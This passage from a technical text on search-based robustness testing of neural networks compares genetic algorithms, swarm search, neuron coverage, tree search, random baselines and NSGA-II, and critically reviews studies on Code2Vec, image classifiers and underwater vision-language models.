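| shift, blur, rotate | 0.08 | put contrast back |
| contrast, blur, rotate | −0.03 | leave the shift out |
| contrast, rotate | 0.24 | put blur back |
| contrast, blur | 0.11 | put the rotation back |
| blur, rotate | 0.10 | put contrast back |

The last run is necessary because the program first tested the contrast step while the shift was still in the list. After five runs, three steps remain, and removing any one of them makes the network classify the sign correctly again.

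This may not be the shortest failing sequence. Blur and the shift might be enough by themselves, and the program never tried that pair. To be certain, it would have to try every shorter sequence that keeps the remaining steps in their original order. Four steps give only 14 of these, not counting the empty one, so the program could try them all here. Twenty steps give more than a million, so it is more practical to drop one step at a time, perhaps repeating the process with the steps in a different order.

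The same idea can be used to reduce the strength of each change. Bartlett and colleagues pick one altered pixel at random and move its colour back towards the original in stages of 20%, for as long as the network stays wrong. If the pixel reaches its original colour, they remove it from the list of altered pixels. The procedure ends after 30 failed attempts in a row. They found that it reduced both the number of altered pixels and the total colour difference, even for attacks that a search had already tried to keep small. A tester could reduce a rotation from 4 degrees to 3 in the same way. The reduced failure is closer to the point where the network's answer changes, so the tester should save the original failure as well.

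### A genetic algorithm on Java programs

In *Searching for Quality*, Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023) tested a genetic algorithm against random search on Code2Vec, a network that takes the body of a Java method and suggests a name for it. Code2Vec samples paths through the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program nest inside one another, rather than reading the program as text. The F1 score, between 0 and 1, measures how well the suggested name matches the real one, word by word. If the method is called `getUserName` and the network suggests `getName`, both suggested words are right but one of the three real words is missing, so the F1 is 0.8.

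The search could use seven edits that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged:

- wrapping an expression in `if(true)`
- putting it in the `else` branch of `if(false)`
- adding an unused variable
- renaming a variable
- renaming a parameter
- wrapping an expression in a small function that returns it unchanged (an identity lambda)
- adding a neutral element, such as `+ 0`, to an expression

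A candidate is a list of up to 20 pairs, each containing a node in the syntax tree and the edit to apply there. The population holds ten candidates, which start with one random edit each. Each parent is the winner of a tournament among four candidates. If the four are always different, the three worst of the ten can never become parents. Crossover swaps the entries at the same randomly chosen positions in two parents' lists; if one list is longer, its tail stays unchanged. The algorithm then mutates half of the children. Mutation adds edits 80% of the time and removes one the other 20%, to stop the lists from growing without benefit. The algorithm selects the next ten candidates by elitism, which keeps the fittest.

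In the adding step, the program adds a first edit with probability $2/3$, a second with probability $(2/3)^2$, and so on until a draw fails. Applis and colleagues put the average at three edits, but the rule as they describe it adds only about one, which matters to anyone reimplementing the step.

Computing the objective for one population took between 2 and 10 minutes, while selection, crossover and mutation took less than 10 seconds. The cost of the search was therefore almost entirely the cost of running the network. Both algorithms had a limit of 360 minutes, and the genetic algorithm also stopped after eight generations without improvement, which usually happened after about four hours. Applis and colleagues drew a sample of 350 from about 6,000 Java methods and ran each algorithm ten times. These are some of the results:

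| Generation | F1, random search | F1, genetic algorithm | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The effect size $\hat{A}_{12}$ is the chance that a randomly picked run of the genetic algorithm did better than a randomly picked run of random search, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The measured value was 0.99, so the genetic algorithm did better in nearly every pairing. It lowered F1 by 10 points in total, while random search lowered it by 3.

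It is less clear exactly what these figures measure. The paper defines the search for a single program and counts 14,000 runs (350 programs, two algorithms, ten repetitions, two objectives). But all the experiments together took about 400 hours of computation, far too little for 14,000 searches lasting hours each, and according to the discussion, the set-up changed every program in the sample. So each run most likely looked for edits that lower the average over the whole sample. That would make the result good evidence of a general weakness in Code2Vec, but a tester couldn't learn from it how often a search succeeds on a given program.

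The best lists consisted mostly of edits that wrapped code in `if(true)` or in identity lambdas, and renaming variables was the rarest edit. Applis and colleagues attribute this to how Code2Vec samples paths from a program's syntax tree. The redundant condition adds six nodes to the tree and the lambda adds five, which changes many of the sampled paths, whereas renaming a variable adds no nodes. This finding is useful for debugging because it points to a cause.

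Applis and colleagues assume that the edited programs behave exactly like the originals, but admit that they may be unrealistic, for example because they contain too many nested conditions. The change in F1 grew almost in proportion to the number of edits, so the programs that lowered F1 the most were the ones a developer was least likely to write. An attempt to reward short lists of edits by adding their length to the objective, with equal weight, failed. Longer lists did more damage, but the length term offset it, so the objective hardly changed and the search did little better than random. Searches with two separate objectives avoid this problem.

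Applis and colleagues also searched for edits that would change the mean reciprocal rank, a second measure of quality that depends on how high the correct name stands in the network's list of suggestions. These searches failed, but the edits that lowered F1 raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.56 to 0.68, so edits that change it do exist. The network therefore did worse by one measure and better by the other on the same edited programs. Applis and colleagues suspect that the searches failed because of the search itself or because Code2Vec's training used only F1. Either way, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a network is robust.

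### Swarm search on images

A swarm algorithm needs every candidate to be a list of numbers of fixed length, such as an angle and an amount of darkening. In particle swarm optimisation, the best-known of these algorithms, each candidate has a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, and remembers the best position $p$ it has visited. The whole swarm shares its best position $g$. In every round,

$$v \leftarrow w v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

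where $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are settings and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers. Suppose a candidate stands still at 2 degrees of rotation and 0.05 of darkening. Its own best position is 4 degrees and 0.05, and the swarm's best is 6 degrees and 0.15. If both products $c_1 r_1$ and $c_2 r_2$ happen to be 0.5, the candidate moves by $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ degrees and by $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ of darkening, to 5 degrees and 0.10. Moves like this work well for strengths, but a plain swarm algorithm leaves the order alone, since there is nothing between one order and the next.

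Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) tried seven swarm algorithms in *DeepEvolution*, most of them inspired by animal behaviour. Each vector holds the strengths of five pixel-value changes (contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and random noise) and four geometric ones (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). The program applies the pixel-value changes in sequence, then applies each geometric change separately to the result. No image therefore receives more than one geometric change, and a single vector yields up to five test images. Ben Braiek and Khomh kept the strengths within hand-tuned ranges. They also rejected any image whose structural similarity to its seed, a measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure, fell below a hand-tuned threshold.

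The objective ignores the correct class altogether. It counts neurons:

$$\text{Fitness} = 0.1 \times N_{\text{local}} + 1.0 \times N_{\text{global}}$$

Here $N_{\text{local}}$ is the number of neurons that the altered image activates but its seed doesn't, and $N_{\text{global}}$ is the number it activates that no earlier test has. The program stores any wrong answers it finds along the way.

Ben Braiek and Khomh ran each algorithm with ten candidates for ten rounds, on a digit reader and on a classifier for the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The original images activated about half of the neurons. The table shows what each algorithm had reached with 100 seed images:

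| Algorithm | Digits: neurons covered (%) | Digits: wrong outputs | Photographs: neurons covered (%) | Photographs: wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 96.4 | 963 | 98.0 | 642 |
| Cuckoo search | 96.1 | 3,499 | 98.3 | 3,001 |
| Grey wolf | 94.6 | 2,411 | 97.8 | 1,929 |
| Moth flame | 95.1 | 2,955 | 97.5 | 2,387 |
| Multi-verse | 90.1 | 774 | 96.5 | 764 |
| Particle swarm | 94.0 | 2,913 | 97.5 | 2,403 |
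| Whale | 95.9 | 3,601 | 97.7 | 2,335 |

These results only weakly support coverage as an objective, although Ben Braiek and Khomh take them as support because every algorithm raised coverage and found wrong outputs. On the digits, the bat algorithm covered the most neurons but found the second-fewest wrong outputs. On the photographs, it had the second-highest coverage and found the fewest wrong outputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh attribute its low count to a lack of diversity in its candidates, but coverage was supposed to measure diversity.

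The counts are also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Ten candidates, ten rounds and five images per vector would make 500 images per seed, or 50,000 for 100 seeds, before any rejections. On that estimate, the whale algorithm's 3,601 wrong outputs on digits would be about 7% of the images. There is no random-search baseline that draws the same nine strengths from the same ranges, so we can't tell how many of the wrong outputs are due to the swarm.

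Ben Braiek and Khomh checked a random sample of all the generated images, large enough for a 5% margin of error, and found the sampled images correct. The sample included failures only by chance. A sample with that margin needs about 380 images. If 7% of the generated images were failures, the sample contained about 27 of them, and for the bat algorithm on photographs the expected number would be around five. Damaged images are also most likely to be found among the failures, so the check is weak evidence that the images that fooled the network were correct.

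Their second experiment doesn't need the missing labels. Developers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it fits on a small device. Ben Braiek and Khomh compared the digit reader, which has 32-bit weights, with a 16-bit version and counted the images that the two classified differently. Such an image shows that quantisation changed the network's behaviour, even if the image is unreadable. With 100 seeds, the seven algorithms found between 66 and 136 of these images, while TensorFuzz, an earlier tool from Google, found 17 with the same number of tests. But TensorFuzz only adds random noise, whereas DeepEvolution has nine kinds of change available, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better search and how much from the larger set of transformations.

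### The dispute over neuron coverage

The argument for neuron coverage is an analogy with code coverage. A test suite that never runs a line of code can't expose a defect in it, and proponents hope the same is true of neurons that no test activates. At the threshold of 0.75 that Pei and colleagues used, the complete test set of 10,000 digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit readers, which left many for new tests to activate. They also found that including coverage in the objective made the generated images more varied, as measured by their pixel distance from the seed.

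Even researchers who liked the idea objected to the single threshold. *DeepGauge* (2018) points out that neurons' output ranges differ widely, so a value that is extreme for one neuron is normal for another. It offers finer criteria. One divides each neuron's output range during training into many sections and counts how many the tests reach.

The more serious objection is that activating new neurons may have little to do with finding faults. According to *D-Score* (2023), which summarises earlier evaluations, raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more lopsided mix of predicted classes. DeepHunter's run on ResNet-20, in which plain neuron coverage led to no errors, also supports this objection. *NPC* (2022) reports that neuron coverage rose as test sets contained more naturally occurring errors, but did not always rise with more adversarial examples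 (inputs crafted to fool the network). *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of networks that learned to play a simple driving game, in which high coverage didn't go with high scores. That evidence is indirect, since a player's score doesn't measure how many failures a test finds.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined an earlier comparison and confirmed that searches driven by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow the gradient. They also found that retraining a network on the gradient method's failures did not repair the failures found by the coverage method, even when both methods could use only smooth transformations. Coverage may therefore lead to a different kind of failure, which would be a reason to run both searches. However, the coverage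 count may not be the cause of this difference, because a random search might also find failures that the gradient method misses.

Defenders have tried to build a better measure. The most prominent attempt, Neural Coverage, comes from Yuan and colleagues in 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show with a small example what goes wrong. Two tests that give a neuron the outputs $+10$ and $-10$ have a variance of 100. Add two tests with outputs $+5$ and $-5$, and the variance falls to

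$$\frac{10^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2}{4} = 62.5$$

The larger test suite now has less "coverage" than the smaller one it contains. Yuan and colleagues prevent this by updating the value only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. With the tens first, the result is 100, and with the fives first it is 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

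Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers judge such measures. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of adversarial examples should score higher than an ordinary test set because it reveals more faults. But coverage describes how much of the system the tests have reached, not how good they are at finding faults. One test that crashes an ordinary program can have lower coverage than a large suite that passes, and nobody considers this a flaw in coverage. If Kim and colleagues are right, some of the evidence against neuron coverage is also irrelevant, at least where coverage serves as a measure of thoroughness. That evidence still matters when coverage is used as a search objective, because then it has to lead to failures. Kim and colleagues accept that Neural Coverage could still be useful for guiding test generation, apart from its tendency to fall, and consider that part of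 the original experiments sound.

Surveys and large comparisons from the last two years give little reason to prefer neuron coverage as an objective. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies and concluded that current coverage measures often correlate only weakly with error detection. They also noted that the evidence is narrow, since 64 of the studies used the same collection of handwritten digits.

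*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) reports 84 searches that combined seven coverage criteria, three ways of choosing the next seed and four image collections. The choice of criterion hardly affected the final coverage or the benefit of retraining on the failures, but it greatly affected how long the search took. Searches took about 18.6 hours on average when guided by neuron coverage, and more than 52 with *DeepGauge*'s finer sections. They took about two hours with a simple alternative that measures how far an input's representation near the network's output lies from the average for its class.

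How the program chose its seeds mattered more. One method repeatedly used the same 7% of the available images, and networks retrained on the failures it found lost an average of 21 points of accuracy on the original test images. With the two methods that used more seeds, accuracy on those test images stayed roughly stable. All 84 searches used coverage guidance, so it is unclear whether the seven criteria performed alike because all of them help or because none of them adds much to making random changes and checking the answer.

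If a tester can see the network's scores, the margin is a more natural objective than coverage because it measures how close the network is to a wrong answer. A sequence can activate a hundred new neurons while the score for "stop" stays at 0.94. Coverage could still help as a secondary criterion by keeping the search from returning the same failure repeatedly, though measuring the distance between sequences may do that with less computation.

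### Tree search and gradient steps

Tree search suits problems where the order of steps matters. The seed input is the root of the tree, each branch adds one transformation at one strength, and a path from the root is a sequence of transformations. Five transformations at five strengths each make 25 possible steps and 15,625 paths of length three, so the program has to choose which branches to explore.

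Monte Carlo tree search makes this decision by keeping two numbers for each branch: the average reward $\bar{r}$ of the sequences that began with it, and the number $n$ of times the program has tried it. At every fork, it takes the branch with the highest value of

$$\bar{r} + k \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of tries at that fork and $k$ is a setting. Suppose the reward is the amount by which the margin fell, and the program has made 20 tries (again with invented numbers). Sequences that began with a rotation have an average reward of 0.30 over 12 tries, those that began with darkening 0.20 over 5, and those that began with blur 0.25 over 3. With $k = 0.5$, the values are 0.55 for rotation, 0.59 for darkening and 0.75 for blur. The program tries blur next, although rotation has the best average, because three tries are too few to judge it. It then completes the sequence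 with random steps, measures the margin and updates the averages along the path.

A tree stores information about the beginnings of sequences, which a genetic algorithm loses whenever crossover splits a good beginning. But the tree requires transformation strengths to be limited to a few fixed levels, and it grows too large to manage when sequences are long. Both points are based on how the method works and don't replace an experimental comparison.

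Gradient steps adjust the strengths of the transformations. If rotating by 4.0 degrees gives a margin of 0.400 and rotating by 4.1 degrees gives 0.395, the margin falls by 0.05 per degree and the program should rotate further. If the program has access to the network's weights and the transformations are smooth functions of their strengths, it can calculate all the slopes in one backward pass through the network instead of trying each strength separately, which makes gradient methods very fast. But they can't insert a step or rename a variable, and they need a workaround to search over the order of the steps, such as the blended pictures of Hsiung and colleagues.

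Without access to the weights, the program has to estimate the slopes from the scores and loses much of the advantage. Bartlett and colleagues say one leading method of this kind needs thousands of rounds with hundreds of candidates. In earlier work on 50 photographs, they found that an evolutionary search without gradients was considerably faster. Their single-objective version used 20 candidates and up to 600 generations, and its median success rate was 100%. These figures don't apply to rotation and blur because the search changed individual pixels.

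### When random search is enough

Random search draws sequences within the limits, runs the network on each and keeps the failures. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how common failures are. If a share $q$ of all permitted sequences makes the network fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in $n$ independent draws is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If one sequence in a hundred fails, 300 random draws have about a 95% chance of finding a failure, so a genetic algorithm can add almost nothing. If one in 100,000 fails, that chance drops to about 0.3%, and a genetic algorithm becomes valuable if its objective can guide the search toward failures.

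If the tester sees only the network's answer and not its scores, all sequences that leave the answer right look equally good, so a genetic algorithm has nothing to select on until it finds a failure by chance. In the unsuccessful searches by Applis and colleagues, the edits in the final lists were spread almost evenly over the seven types, as random draws would be, which is a sign of the same problem. They also mention earlier studies in software engineering in which random search beat evolutionary algorithms.

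Any claim that a cleverer algorithm works should therefore include a comparison with random search. Both algorithms need the same transformations, the same limits and the same budget, counted in network runs or hours. A genetic algorithm with ten candidates and 15 generations uses at least 150 network runs per seed input, so random search should get the same number. Because both methods rely on chance, each search should be repeated several times and all the results reported. Ten repetitions are a reasonable minimum for a difference as large as the one in the Java experiment. A significance test shows whether the difference could be luck, and an effect size such as $\hat{A}_{12}$ shows whether it is big enough to matter.

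The tester should also decide in advance what to count. Counting distinct combinations of transformations, after shortening the sequences, is fairer than counting wrong outputs because genetic algorithms tend to converge. If one run finds 500 failures, they may all be the same sequence with slightly different angles, while 50 failures from random search may involve ten different combinations.

A random run can estimate how common failures are, which a genetic algorithm can't do even where it finds them faster. If 12 of 1,000 random sequences make the network fail, failures occupy about 1.2% of the permitted space, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. The share of a genetic algorithm's candidates that fail can't be used this way because the algorithm steers its search toward failures. The random estimate still depends on the ranges that the tester chose, and it equals the failure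 rate in use only if tilts, shadows and blur are as common in use as in the random draws.

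## Finding failures with the smallest change

The searches described so far score a sequence only by its effect on the network. Larger changes usually have a larger effect, so selection favours them. Over generations, the angles grow towards their limits, the pictures get darker and the lists of edits get longer. Many of the resulting failures come from inputs that nobody would consider a fair test.

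*Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face. Searches guided only by the size of the error produced simulated faces on which the network badly misplaced more than 93% of the points on average, compared with 41% for random search. But many of the errors were unavoidable, for example because a shadow hid the point, and Ul Haq and colleagues say these should not count as failures. An objective that rewards only error does not distinguish them from errors the network could have avoided.

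Text can degrade in the same way. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) gives the example of a customer's comment, "Nothing - All good for purpose", which repeated deletions turn into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe". If a language model misses the praise in the second version, the failure doesn't reveal much of a weakness.

The usual remedy is to give the search a second objective, minimizing the size of the change. The tester can combine the two objectives into one score or keep them separate.

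### Why a single combined score can stall

Hyun and colleagues multiply the failure rate by the similarity between the original and the altered text. In their illustration, lightly misspelled texts have a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. Garbled texts have a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, for a score of 0.07. Ranking by failure rate alone would have put the garbled texts first. The product still sets a fixed trade-off between the two measures, though, because a sequence that halves the similarity scores higher whenever it more than doubles the failure rate.

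A more common choice is a weighted sum, in which the search maximises the damage minus a weight $w$ times the size of the change. In the experiment by Applis and colleagues, more edits to a program did more damage. Suppose that each edit lowers the network's F1 score by exactly 0.02, and that the size is the number of edits $k$. The combined score is then

$$0.02\,k - w\,k = (0.02 - w)\,k$$

With $w = 0.02$, every list of edits scores zero, so selection can't favor any list and the search becomes random. Changing the weight doesn't make a list of five edits score best. At $w = 0.01$ the longest permitted list scores best, and at $w = 0.03$ the empty list does.

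Damage is rarely exactly proportional to size, so a weighted sum often gives a usable answer. But as Srinivas and Deb (1994) pointed out, that answer depends largely on the weights, and a tester seldom has a good reason to choose one weight over another. For example, the tester would have to decide how many degrees of rotation should count as much as a 0.1 drop in the margin.

### Pareto fronts and NSGA-II

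The alternative is to compare sequences on damage and size of change separately. One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The sequences that no other sequence dominates form the Pareto front. On the front, a tester can get more damage only by accepting a larger change.

The standard algorithm for finding such a front is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002) as an improvement on the method of Srinivas and Deb. Like the genetic algorithm in the stop-sign example, it uses crossover and mutation, but it has a different rule for deciding which sequences survive.

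Suppose the population holds three sequences for the stop sign and produces three children, one of which the program discards for breaking a limit. Five sequences remain, and their values here are invented. Each transformation adds to its sequence's size the fraction of its permitted range that it uses, so a rotation at half its limit adds 0.5. Lower is better for both size and margin, and a margin below zero means that the network misclassifies the sign.

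| Sequence | Size of change | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.02 |
| D | 1.6 | −0.60 |
| E | 1.4 | 0.10 |

The program begins with non-dominated sorting. For each sequence, it counts how many others dominate it. C dominates E because C is a smaller change and leaves a lower margin. No other sequence dominates another, so A, B, C and D have a count of zero and form the first front. The program then sets these four aside and repeats the count, which puts E in the second front.

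Only three places are available, and the first front has four members. To choose among them, the program calculates each sequence's crowding distance, which shows how far apart its neighbours on the front are. A and D, at the two ends, get an infinite distance and always stay. For the others, the program takes the gap between the two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective on the front, and adds the results. The neighbours of C are B and D:

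$$\frac{1.6 - 0.6}{1.4} + \frac{0.55 - (-0.60)}{1.30} = 0.714 + 0.885 = 1.599$$

The same calculation for B, with neighbours A and C, gives $0.714 + 0.554 = 1.268$. C lies in an emptier part of the front than B, so the program keeps A, C and D and drops B and E. It then picks parents for the next generation in tournaments between two sequences. The sequence from the better front wins, or the one with the larger crowding distance if both come from the same front.

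A weighted sum would have missed C, even though C is what the tester was looking for, the smallest change in the table that makes the network misread the sign. If the program minimises the margin plus $w$ times the size, A has the lowest score at $w = 1$ (0.90) and D has the lowest at $w = 0.5$ (0.20). The lowest score switches from D to A as $w$ rises past about 0.93. C doesn't have the lowest score at any weight, because it lies above the straight line between A and D.

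One drawback of NSGA-II is that it always uses some of its evaluations on mild sequences that the network handles correctly. For example, it keeps sequence A, which isn't a failure, because no other sequence changes the picture so little. Another drawback is that the crowding distance depends only on the two objective values. A rotation and a blur with the same size and margin count as crowded, although they may point to different faults.

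### Does the second objective help?

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measured how well such searches work. The team, which overlaps with the one behind TestifAI, first ran all 1,296 combinations of four transformations at six levels on four tasks: classifying small photographs, detecting paraphrases, and two sets of programming problems. This gave them the true Pareto front between the drop in performance and the inputs' similarity to the originals. They then scored each search by how early it found the members of that front. Testing the combinations in random order scores about 0.5, and finding the whole front immediately would score close to 1.

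A search that rewarded only the drop in performance scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order. It tried heavily damaged inputs first, but much of the front lay among less damaged ones. NSGA-II with both objectives scored between 0.646 and 0.730.

However, a search that rewarded only similarity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. Its best score is higher than any two-objective score, so on at least one task it found the front sooner without any information about failures. This probably means that many of the combinations on the front are mild. It also weakens Arif and colleagues' conclusion that both objectives are necessary.

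NSGA-II didn't always beat searches that used a single combined score. Arif and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm and a greedy search that scored each combination by the smaller of its two values, damage and similarity, so a combination scored well only if both were high. They measured similarity in two ways for each task, giving eight comparisons. NSGA-II came first in three, including both for photographs, and one of the two simpler searches came first in the other five. To find the complete front, NSGA-II had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of all combinations, and at the upper end this saves little work over testing them all.

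The evidence for including the size of the change is therefore stronger than the evidence for using NSGA-II. A weighted sum is a poor way to combine the two objectives, but taking the smaller of the two values is reasonable, at least when the tester can put both on a common scale from 0 to 1.

### MetaVLM on underwater images

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, applied NSGA-II to robots that collect trash from the seabed. Their tool, MetaVLM, tests vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The models have to recognise four classes in a picture: animals, vegetation, man-made objects and trash. The tool can use six transformations:

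| Transformation | Setting | Value for no change | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle | 0° | −5° to 5° |
| Scaling | zoom factor | 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Histogram equalisation (evens out the spread of brightness) | clip limit | 1 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Downsampling (lowers the resolution) | scale factor | 1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Shear | horizontal coefficient | 0 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Shift | share of the width | 0 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

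Each candidate has an on/off switch and a value for each of the six transformations, making twelve entries. The program applies the active transformations in a fixed order, so the search covers which transformations to use and how strongly, but not their order. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that another order could give different results.

The size of the change is

$$f_{\text{trans}} = \sum_{j \in \text{active}} \frac{|\theta_j - \theta_j^{n}|}{\theta_j^{\max}}$$

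where $\theta_j$ is the chosen value, $\theta_j^{n}$ the value for no change, and $\theta_j^{\max}$ the largest permitted deviation. A rotation of 3 degrees uses $3/5 = 0.6$ of its range and a shift of 0.02 uses $0.02/0.03 = 0.67$, so the two together have a size of 1.27. With all six at full strength the size would be 6.

Equal shares of the permitted ranges don't produce equal visible changes. The images in the experiment were 1,920 pixels wide. For a point 480 pixels from the centre, a tenth of the permitted range is a movement of about 14 pixels when zooming in, 6 when shifting the picture and 4 when rotating it. Scaling counts as a small change by this measure simply because its range is wide.

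The other objective is the change in the model's output. Yousaf and colleagues tested two models, BLIP and CLIP. BLIP counts the items it finds in each class, so they compare the counts before and after the transformation. A difference of $d$ contributes $d/(d+1)$, which is 0.5 for one item and 0.75 for three. For CLIP, which gives a confidence score for each class, they add up the differences in the scores.

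They ran both NSGA-II and random search ten times on each of 30 underwater photographs. To compare the resulting fronts, they calculated the hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed reference point, which grows as the front includes smaller changes or larger effects. The table groups the photographs, identified by number, by which method had a significantly larger hypervolume.

| Better method | CLIP | BLIP |
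|---|---|---|
| MetaVLM | 1, 4, 5, 8, 11, 15, 16, 17, 21, 23, 24, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30 | 4, 9, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18, 21, 22, 27, 30 |
| Random search | 10 | 2, 6, 7, 12, 19, 24, 25 |
| No significant difference | 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13, 14, 18, 19, 20, 22, 25 | 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11, 14, 20, 23, 26, 28, 29 |

MetaVLM won on 16 photographs and lost on one with CLIP, and won on 11 and lost on 7 with BLIP. With 60 comparisons at the 5% level, about three would look significant by chance even if the methods were equally good, so the single loss on CLIP may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses on BLIP, because five of the seven had p-values of 0.003 or less. On photograph 24, MetaVLM did better on CLIP and random search did better on BLIP, so the result depends on the model as well as the photograph.

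Yousaf and colleagues suggest that large changes in BLIP's output are easier to find, and their other figures support this. Random search changed at least one of BLIP's counts in 37.8% of cases even when it applied only one transformation. Counts also change in whole numbers, so there is often nothing to show that the search is getting closer to a change. The experiment can't support their further conclusion that BLIP is less reliable than CLIP for this task, because it measured the two models' outputs in different ways.

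MetaVLM found smaller changes than random search. For BLIP, 74.6% of its sequences used a single transformation, and for CLIP, 93.8% used three or fewer. Random search used every number from one to six equally often, so half of its sequences had four or more, which makes it a weak baseline when size is one of the objectives. A random search that drew short sequences more often would have been a harder test without needing extra computation.

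### What counts as a violation

Yousaf and colleagues measure how often transformed inputs violate the metamorphic relation that the output should stay the same. For BLIP, any change in the count it outputs is a violation. For CLIP, a violation is a shift of at least 1, 3 or 5 percentage points in the confidence of any class. The table below combines their violation rates for one to six transformations, weighted by how often each number of transformations occurred.

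| Model and rule | MetaVLM: sequences with a violation | Random search: sequences with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, shift of 1 point | 91% | 74% |
| CLIP, shift of 3 points | 39% | 12% |
| CLIP, shift of 5 points | 7% | 0.6% |
| BLIP, any changed count | 91% | 51% |

For CLIP, nearly all of the sequences break the relation or hardly any do, depending on how strict the rule is. The strictness also affects how much the search seems to help. MetaVLM's rate is only 1.2 times that of random search at the 1-point threshold, but about 12 times at 5 points.

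None of the three thresholds separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence in the correct label "trash" for a picture of a plastic bag rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the change is a violation under all three, even though the answer is still correct. And if "trash" scores 0.401 and "animal" 0.399, a change of 0.005 in each can reverse their order without exceeding any of the thresholds. Yousaf and colleagues also chose the 30 photographs because BLIP had classified them correctly, but didn't require the same of CLIP, so some of CLIP's violations may start from a wrong answer.

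The rule for BLIP has a different problem, which is that the correct count can change. If the program zooms in by a factor of 1.3 and the frame stays the same size, only $1/1.3^2$, or 59%, of the original scene remains visible. A fish near the edge may leave the picture, and the model would then be right to count one fewer. Scaling alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations that MetaVLM found in BLIP, more than any other transformation or combination. Fish leaving the frame are unlikely to explain all of these, since the counts changed by 3.4 items on average when a violation involved a single transformation, and by 8.4 when it involved two. Determining how many were true failures would require looking at the pictures, or at least checking that every object is still inside the frame.

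### Repeating a transformation within a shared range

A search for small changes can also break one large change into several smaller ones. The composite changes of Hsiung and colleagues use each of the five transformations once. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, extended these by allowing repeats, up to a total of eight steps. They divided each transformation's original range among its uses, so two rotations can each turn the picture by up to 5 degrees instead of 10.

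NSGA-II searched for sequences that gave the network low accuracy and a small $L_2$ distance, which is based on squared pixel differences. In every generation, Sun and colleagues also took one good sequence and tried to improve it by replacing one step at a time, then by adding a step. This part of the search used a weighted sum. Smaller weights led to lower accuracy and larger weights to smaller distances, as Srinivas and Deb would have predicted.

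On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, the success rate was 49.1%, compared with 35.5% for the original method. The average distance was smaller too, and the attack took less time because it used fewer gradient steps. A test on a hardened ImageNet network shows where the gain came from:

| Success rate (%) | Each transformation once | Repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 25.8 | 43.6 |
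| Step-by-step improvement | 32.1 | 55.0 |

Allowing repeats raised the success rate by 18 to 23 percentage points, while using guided instead of random search raised it by 6 to 11. Random search with repeats beat guided search without them. Each method was tested on only one sequence, but which sequences were permitted seems to have mattered more than which algorithm was used.

Sun and colleagues explain that repeats can help even if the total range stays the same, because each one gives the program a new random starting strength. From any one start, following the gradient can lead to a poor stopping point. They tested this with rotation alone, where one, two and three rotations succeeded on 8.3%, 8.7% and 9.7% of the images. The increase fits their explanation but is small compared with the gain of almost 14 points on CIFAR-10. The rest of that gain may come from the new orders that repeats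 make possible, or from total ranges that don't stay quite the same.

For rotation, sharing is exact, because two turns of 5 degrees add up to 10. Saturation works by multiplication. Its permitted factors run from 0.7 to 1.3, and halving the distance from 1 gives a range of 0.85 to 1.15 for each of two uses. Applied twice, the extremes are

$$0.85^2 = 0.7225 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.15^2 = 1.3225$$

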